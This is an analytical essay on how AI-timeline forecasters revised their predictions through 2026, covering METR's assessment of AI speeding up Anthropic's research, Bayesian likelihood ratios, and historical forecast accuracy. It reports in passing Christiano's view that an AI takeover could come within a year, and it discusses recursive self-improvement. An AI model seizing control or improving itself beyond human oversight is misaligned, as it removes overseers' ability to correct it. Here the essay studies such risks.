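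Cotra's 2026 medians are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants. The difference between these dates and 2040 doesn't measure how far her forecast moved, because the milestones are different. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that when timelines are only a few years long, changing the definition can double or triple the median. She distinguishes parity from "adequacy", when AI could make at least some progress with no humans involved, and from "supremacy", when removing the humans would speed up progress. She wouldn't have been very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, and she thinks supremacy there might follow within a year of parity. Someone who shared all her views could therefore date "automated AI research" to 2026 or to 2031, depending on the definition.

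Within two months, Cotra decided that one of her forecasts was too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra didn't take it literally. But the model had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours, which would require the time horizon to double roughly every three months for the rest of the year.

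She nevertheless kept her 10% chance of fully automated AI research in 2026. After she published it in January, other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high, but the news from February made it feel about right again. She still thought AI lacked research judgment and creativity, but she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled out automation soon.

### Dates that stay put

Some forecasters have hardly changed their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kurzweil still predicted 2029 in a 2024 book, and Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in a 2023 interview.

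A forecaster who repeats the same date over the years expects a shorter wait each time. Someone who said 2028 in 2000 and says it again in 2026 has gone from expecting a wait of 28 years to expecting a wait of two. A forecaster who always says "thirty years away" is postponing the date by a year every year.

Whether a forecaster should keep the same median date as time passes depends on the rest of the distribution. If Legg or Kurzweil had given almost no chance to AGI before 2020, its absence until then gave them no reason to change their dates. Suppose someone else's median in 2000 was also 2028, but they gave a 20% chance to AGI before 2015 and 1% to each year after 2028. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2015 and there was no other news, their median should have moved to 2038. They could have justified keeping 2028 only if they had seen enough progress to make their median ten years earlier.

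A forecaster's date may hold steady because the model behind it is good, because encouraging news happened to offset the years that passed without AGI, or because the forecaster wasn't paying attention. The method that Kurzweil and Legg used doesn't settle which explanation is right. They compared the power of computers with an estimate of how many operations the brain performs each second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who helped pioneer this approach, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. People also quote the old predictions that still look plausible and forget the others, which creates a selection effect.

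### How Bayesian were the revisions?

None of these forecasters stated how likely their evidence was if AGI is near and how likely it was if AGI isn't. Where they gave probabilities for the same event before and after, though, we can work out the likelihood ratio they must have had in mind:

| Forecaster and event | Before | After | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 to early 2020: AI matches humans by 2040 | 30% | 40% | 1.6 in favour |
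| Cotra, 2020 to 2022: transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3.1 in favour |
| Greenblatt, 2025: full automation of AI research before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 1.9 against |
| Greenblatt, early 2026: the same | 15% | 26% | 2.0 in favour |
| Greenblatt, stated in advance: powerful AI by early 2027 | 6% | 15% | 2.8 in favour |

These ratios are all modest. Each of Greenblatt's two reversals needed evidence only about twice as likely on one view as on the other, though they look dramatic on a chart, and the two almost cancel out. We can't calculate these ratios for most of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions, because a median alone doesn't determine the probability of any other date.

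Cotra did this calculation herself in 2022. She worked backwards from credences she had already chosen, and her ratio covers new thinking as well as new observations. A ratio can be calculated this way from any two credences, so it doesn't show that the revision was right. But it does give critics a specific claim to dispute, that what she had learned was three times as likely in a world with transformative AI by 2036 as in one without it.

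In March 2026, Christiano wrote that "we are now around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. He seems to have meant that his earlier forecasts implied only about a 10% chance of progress this fast. How far this should shift a forecast also depends on how likely the same progress was under a more aggressive view. If that probability was 30%, the likelihood ratio would be about 3 to 1 in favor of the more aggressive view.

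Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, quotes this remark in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and explains how he revised his own forecast. He sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him. Five developments, such as useful AI agents arriving about a year early, pointed to AGI sooner. AI's continued failure at messy work, such as running a café, pointed to later AGI. Overall, he moved his forecast about one year earlier. Time horizons were doubling every four months, which impressed him, but he had expected it and so was right not to revise his forecast in response. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed 5.5 months, so they were right to revise theirs a lot.

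Wiblin also took back part of an earlier update. In January he had argued that much of AI's recent progress came from using more computing power for each answer, which would eventually make AI more expensive than human workers. A later analysis found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Wiblin shortened his forecast after dropping this mistaken reason for long timelines, even though AI had shown no new abilities.

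In April, the AI Futures Project came close to making a proper likelihood argument. Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did. The forecasters reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected AC by 2029, this would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be evidence for it, "though far from conclusive". The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak, as invented numbers can show. Suppose the chance of hearing such predictions is 95% if AC will arrive by 2029 and 80% if it won't, since companies always contain some optimists. Hearing them then favours AC by 2029 by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, while hearing none would have counted against it by 4 to 1.

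Forecasters' stated reasons can also leave out social pressure. In 2022, Cotra worried that she was revising her forecast too slowly because a big revision would make people doubt her earlier judgment. She also saw pressure to shorten her timelines, since most of her friends had short ones and nearly all the criticism she heard was that hers were too long. Using likelihood ratios doesn't correct for these pressures, and few forecasters mention them.

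Nearly all of these revisions concern when AI will arrive, and far fewer concern how long takeoff will last. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the median time from full automation of coding to superintelligence at about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. In April 2026 Kokotajlo made changes that slightly sped up his forecast takeoff, without giving a reason, and in August the AI Futures Project slowed its model's takeoff by adding training runs. Only one takeoff revision drew on a new measurement. According to the AI Futures Project, early results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI's research judgment, suggested that this skill was improving faster than the group had thought. Lifland raised his value for the model's parameter for that improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo left his at 3.

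## What happens when evidence surprises the forecaster's model?

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts lasted less than three months. On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Five days later, the AI Futures Project announced shorter timelines and named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3x or 3x wouldn't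 have surprised them.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. It rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9x speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x), according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). But other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and the figure fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's two explanations for the lower figure were that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

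METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but they thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence alone. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence when they made their estimate of "about twice", so a reader who accepts that estimate has already taken the evidence into account. They also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

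### From 2x to 1.7x

To compare METR's findings with their model, the forecasters needed to know how much faster progress was because of AI alone. Lifland and colleagues estimated this at 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.72x. Other figures in METR's range give quite different answers:

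| Total speed-up | AI's share of the extra speed | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.24x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.72x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.6x |

Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. In a model Greenblatt built, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast.

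The 1.7x figure put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

### Keeping the futures that fit

The forecasters then made the model take account of the news by filtering its simulations, which works like this:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain parameter at random from the ranges chosen in August.
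2. Run the model with those values, and record both the speed-up from AI in November 2026 and the date when SAR arrives.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Throw away every run in which the November speed-up doesn't match the observed 1.7x.
5. Find the median SAR date among the runs that remain.

This is the same calculation as counting imaginary worlds, with simulated futures as the worlds. The forecaster doesn't have to change the parameters by hand, because values that rarely lead to a 1.7x speed-up mostly disappear when the forecaster discards the runs without one.

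The filtered runs had a median SAR date of February 2027, only three months after the forecasters published them. In the median case, AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing and judging experiments, already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. Critics can check this estimate. If researchers at Anthropic think AI's judgment is still far worse than a typical colleague's, the filter kept the wrong runs.

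The forecasters also tried a second condition, that AI had already sped up progress by 1.2x in May. This made their forecast of SAR later, even though it added another observation of AI helping, because a higher starting point means the speed-up grew more slowly on its way to 1.7x. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months takes the extra speed from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the speed-up in May had been only 1.1x, the extra speed would have doubled about every 2.1 months.

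### Does the filter respect METR's range?

Filtering on 1.7x treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Even if AI's share of the extra speed is 80%, METR's range allows for an AI speed-up of 1.24x, and filtering on that value would keep a very different set of futures.

A better method keeps every run but gives it a weight, equal to the chance that METR would have published such a report if that run were true. In this invented example there are 1,000 runs:

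| AI speed-up in November 2026 | Runs | Chance of SAR by the end of 2027 | Chance of a report like METR's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.3x | 800 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.3x to 1.7x | 160 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.7x or more | 40 | 90% | 60% |

Before the report, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is about 20%. A filter that keeps only the last row raises it to 90%. Weighting the rows instead makes them count for 40, 48 and 24 runs, and raises the chance to 44%. The report is much more likely if the speed-up is large, but the model started with so few runs of that kind that they still make up only about a fifth of the weighted total.

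This doesn't prove that the filtered date is too early. The weighted answer is lower mainly because the model assigned large speed-ups such a low probability, and the surprise is a reason to doubt that probability. If the three rows had started with equal numbers of runs, the weighted answer would have been 73%. METR's range may already include some scepticism, since Mowshowitz reports that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Combining a cautious estimate with a model that assigns large speed-ups a low probability would count some of the same doubts twice.

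The forecasters didn't simply adopt the filtered output. They all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, a much less specific prediction than February. Their individual probabilities that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. ronbodkin cites July 2027 as the group's median prediction for TED-AI, so the forecaster at 35% must have made a large allowance for the model being wrong.

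### Simpler ways to get a date

Lifland and colleagues also made several forecasts without the full model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
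| Use Tom Davidson's toy model of the feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the parameters. In the third row, the December date assumes that staff reported their past uplift accurately, while the July date assumes that AI provided no meaningful help a year earlier. As with the May condition, less help in the past leads to an earlier date, because AI must have improved faster to reach its current level. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an accelerating feedback loop.

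Most of these dates are later than February 2027, partly because the straight-line methods don't let AI speed up its own improvement any further. The straight line for research taste also starts from a lower level of taste than the filtered runs usually have.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several depend on Anthropic's data or on what its staff believe about their own productivity. If the company's past year was unusual, for example because it fixed a long-standing problem in training, several of the dates would be too early. The straight-line extrapolations are still useful because they don't depend on the steep feedback that critics find hardest to believe. Someone who rejects the full model still has to explain why progress should slow before late 2027.

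### A surprise counts against the model

Filtering a model's simulated runs keeps the ones that match new evidence, but it can't show that the model is bad. It would produce a confident-looking date even if only five runs in a million matched. A forecaster also has to compare how likely the evidence was if the model is sound with how likely it was if the model isn't.

Suppose that in August a forecaster gave the model a 75% chance of being sound. A sound model gave the November data a 4% chance, and the alternatives gave it 20%. The chance that the model is unsound is now

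(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.05 / 0.08 = 63%.

It was 25% before, so the forecaster should now rely more on the fallback than on the model. If the filtered runs give a 90% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, and the fallback, after allowing for the same news, gives 40%, the combined forecast is

0.375 × 90% + 0.625 × 40% = 59%.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the alternatives. If a rival model had assigned the data a probability of 2%, it would have done worse than the AI Futures model, and the chance that the AI Futures model is unsound would *fall* to 14%. This could well be the case, because many people with longer timelines were presumably even more surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

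A sound model may have given a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7x, but METR's range is wide enough that METR could have published the same report if the true figure was lower. In the example with 1,000 runs, the total weight is 112, so the model gave an 11% chance to a report like METR's. If the alternatives gave such a report a 20% chance, the probability that the model is unsound rises only from 25% to 37%.

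A forecaster who treats 1.7x as exact should change the model's dates a lot and also lose a lot of confidence in the model. If the estimate is very noisy, both changes should be smaller. It would be inconsistent to treat the number as exact when filtering and as noisy when judging whether the model has failed.

### Where the model may have gone wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in both the model's parameters and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The first possible mistake they list concerns coding shortly before AC.

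If AI now speeds up coding far more than the model predicted for this stage, that could explain much of the faster progress even while AI's research taste is still poor. SAR requires good taste as well as good code, so it might then be further off than the filtered runs imply. Filtering can't properly account for this possibility, because it only selects among futures that the old equations can produce.

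The model behind *AI 2027* had overestimated early speed-ups, so the AI Futures Project assumed smaller ones in the model that replaced it. METR's report suggests that the new model underestimated them. The group had good reasons for the correction but may have made it too large, which could explain part of the underestimate.

### Other reasons for Anthropic's speed

Whether the model failed depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Karthik Tadepalli largely supported METR's findings in an early explainer but became less comfortable with that position after two more weeks' thought. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but not experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas before a large training run. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed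 up overall progress by 1.24x with no extra help from AI. If this happened at Anthropic, AI and everything else would account for the remaining factor of about 1.5 in the 1.9x speed-up.

Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely did increase experimental compute, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In that case, AI is also indirectly responsible for some of the contribution from compute. The distinction still matters for a forecast, since a company can't raise its spending on chips above trend forever.

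Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up labour as much as reported. In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff were reporting by October that AI made their own work 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even a 7x speed-up seems to have absurd implications. If a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, working seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many people, so Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose AI.

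OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the square-root rule, this is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The comparison is imperfect, since the two companies may get different amounts of help from AI, and GPT-5.2 already helped somewhat. But it's easier to imagine a smaller team than to estimate how long last month's work would have taken without AI.

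Another possible cause is a change in training methods. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, the rate of improvement doubled once at each company, but later at Anthropic. Nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents available in 2024 weren't good enough.

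After a one-time improvement in training, Anthropic's score should keep rising by about 29 points a year, but if AI is increasingly doing the research, the score should rise faster and faster. One year of noisy data can't show whether the slope changed once or is still increasing. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the data quite well. That is still a substantial acceleration, but it is smaller than METR's headline estimate, and the jump may not happen again.

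### Shorter timelines and faster takeoffs

METR's report says more about when AI will automate AI research than about what will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a strong update toward earlier automation but only a moderate one toward an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating afterwards until AI is superintelligent. He divided the feedback loop into three stages:

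- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson thought this link was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in AI's abilities had brought a large increase in useful work.
- **More labour leads to more research overall.** He made only a minor update here. A speed-up of about 2x rules out the view that a fixed supply of computing power would hold research back almost immediately, but the shortage could still come later.
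- **More research leads to better AI.** This also seemed somewhat stronger, since some of the recent progress came from improvements being easier to find than before, as with reinforcement learning.

Davidson adds that sceptics still have to update even if they deny that AI caused the speed-up. If researchers made faster progress without much more labour, each unit of research must be producing larger improvements than people thought, which strengthens the third stage. This argument works if the improvements continue, but it is weaker if nostalgebraist is right, because a one-time gain from a new training method may be weak evidence of how easy the next gain will be.

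In a revised version of *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson noted that the cause might be stronger coding uplift, better performance at research or something else. The difference matters a great deal for takeoff speed, because AI that is excellent at coding may soon run short of good ideas to test, while AI that is good at choosing experiments could make better use of a fixed number of chips.

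Tadepalli makes a similar distinction about a later stage of AI development. In the AI Futures model, going from SAR to TED-AI mostly takes more AI research. People with long timelines often dispute this, because AI may need data from medicine, law and other fields that it can't gather inside a laboratory. METR studied only research at an AI company, so its findings shouldn't change the mind of someone who expects a long delay between SAR and TED-AI. ronbodkin's version of the model, in which a kind of judgment that is hard to check improves more slowly, shows how much the forecast can depend on this.

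### A second measurement, from OpenAI

In late November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

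This evidence is new in some respects, since it comes from a different company and measures a different stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, whereas AECI scores finished models. If Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen only because the company adopted better reinforcement learning, there would be no reason to expect OpenAI's loss to fall faster.

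METR's two analyses are less independent than separate measurements by two teams would be. OpenAI chose the data, a fixed sample of its own code, and made the measurements, while METR only analysed the published numbers. Both companies might also have benefited from the same new chips or ideas. Most importantly, the loss curve alone can't show how much AI contributed.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that publicly known events explain most of the steep fall in loss. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all that research and use computing power that was already available. Loss would then fall steeply even if AI had done none of the research. gw doesn't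 claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it among the possible explanations.

OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but two indices of capability didn't break theirs. According to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that differences in how well models use additional output might explain this. METR presented the idea as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than its usual reports.

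Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a fall in the loss data had a 40% chance of appearing if AI was greatly speeding up research across the industry, and a 20% chance otherwise, because of backlogs like the one gw describes. The fall would then double the odds that AI was having this effect. A forecaster who had gone from 20% to 50% after the Anthropic report would go to 67%. If new chips at both companies could explain both findings, the fall should multiply the odds by a number closer to 1.

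### Who changed their mind, and who didn't

The AI Futures forecasters made the clearest change. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and his co-authors now thought SAR was likely in 2027, so they called for a pause in frontier development or at least a much slower pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. She works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts.

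Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

Mowshowitz himself changed his forecast little. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He thought some people were now overreacting and many were correcting their earlier failure to update. "Were you not paying attention?" he asked. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model.

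Conservation of expected evidence partly supports this complaint. A forecaster who went from 25% to 60% on SAR in 2027 because of the report can't consistently have thought such a report more than 42% likely, since 0.42 × 60% already accounts for the original 25%. People who had followed what the companies were saying might have put the chance considerably higher.

But some of the best evidence wasn't public. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the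 models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't be blamed for missing an estimate they hadn't seen, although the public wording was a fairly strong hint.

Tadepalli found it suspicious that people updated more on evidence in one direction than in the other. Many people, including Tadepalli, had assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks. This is some evidence that AI assistance is not yet the main driver of progress, because if it were, a company with weaker AI should have found it hard to catch up. The evidence is modest, since DeepMind's internal models may still be behind, but people who made a large update after METR's report should have made at least a small one in the opposite direction when DeepMind caught up.

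Another sceptic, Naam (2026), compared forecasts with how employees use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, which was about well-specified tasks, but it makes that conclusion a riskier guide to the untidy work that SAR would have to do.

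Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the forecasters about what follows from faster progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures update, they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this leads to superintelligence, and they expect people and institutions to determine how quickly AI has its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are not like a separate species. METR's report is weak evidence against this position, since a company can improve its models twice as fast while hospitals and courts adopt them no faster. The report would be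 stronger evidence if AI could soon act effectively before institutions adopt it, which is what Christiano fears.

By the end of November, some of the remaining disagreement could be stated as a difference in probabilities. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave around 20%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that the world needed a plan in either case, though their odds differ by a factor of at least four. Their forecasts differ more if the explosion doesn't happen soon, because Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

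## How accurate have these forecasters been, and what does that say about takeoff?

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people could hand over all the problems of science. This was a takeoff forecast, and Good gave dates. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced his guesses to the original texts:

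| Written | What Good expected | When | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | a "really useful artificial brain" | in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | a machine that redesigns itself, and an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any human at all intellectual work | more likely than not by 2000 | – |
| 1970 | the same | about 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

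All of these dates passed without such a machine. But Good gave ranges, changed his mind in print, and made the 1959 date conditional on somebody building the machine within a century, all practices that people now ask of forecasters.

The missed dates are almost no evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Good claimed that one would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and nobody has yet been able to test that claim.

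Some famous failed forecasts from that period are also less clear than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless with other details, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Not everyone was optimistic, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% correctly thought that AI at the level of an adult human was more than fifty years away.

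### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. These dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, including Good's predictions from 1959, 1962 and 1970. A date in that range is soon enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

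They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

A spreadsheet error produced the paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala thought a column showed who was an expert, when it recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Good and Kurzweil therefore each appeared as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, 54% of those from people working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people who were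 neither researchers nor futurists. Predictions do vary between groups, but these percentages don't show which group is more accurate.

The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in a version of this collection came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews.

Kokotajlo doesn't fit the old pattern. His median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020, so the time remaining has shrunk. The best available evidence on whether the date is right is how well he and others have done on questions that already have answers.

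### Scores for 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel had expected even lower scores on both. Todd's forecast of six hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 seemed on track. Most others had forecast three hours, which AI reached in April. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the stated range or on course to be, and the other two greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

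AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and a good assumption was that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. By Christiano's test, which uses world output, there is still no sign of a fast takeoff.

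Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasters did much better for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through the newsletter of a group called AI Digest, predicted where things would stand at the end of that year:

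| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
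| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's median respondent expected AI to score as high on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 as it did. Todd made a later forecast, for a date a year further ahead, but expected a lower score. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends a lot on which forecasters are included. Half of the survey's respondents thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

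Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across all seven questions, about 77% of these contained the result, so as a group they were only slightly overconfident. But on revenue, only 58% did. Epoch AI's explanation is that many people extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* tells a single story, which makes it hard to score in this way. Marcus complained in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that it made one nightmare vivid without giving probabilities for the alternatives. The *AI 2027* team instead compared the pace of real events with the pace in their story.

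*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimates a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are going half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third.

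In February 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score by the middle of 2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

The overall figure depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A simple average of the 15 would have been 75%, and their median was 84%. Time horizons scored 1.04 against a typical path from the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 against the group's originally published graph, which contained an error.

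The score for AI's uplift to research is even harder to interpret. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published its finding that AI tools slowed some programmers down, so their starting estimate was too high. According to the AI Futures Project, uplift had grown by late 2025 to about the level they had assumed for the start of that year. One of the graders said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the revised starting point was the main reason uplift scored only 17%. The score is therefore a poor measure of how fast uplift is growing.

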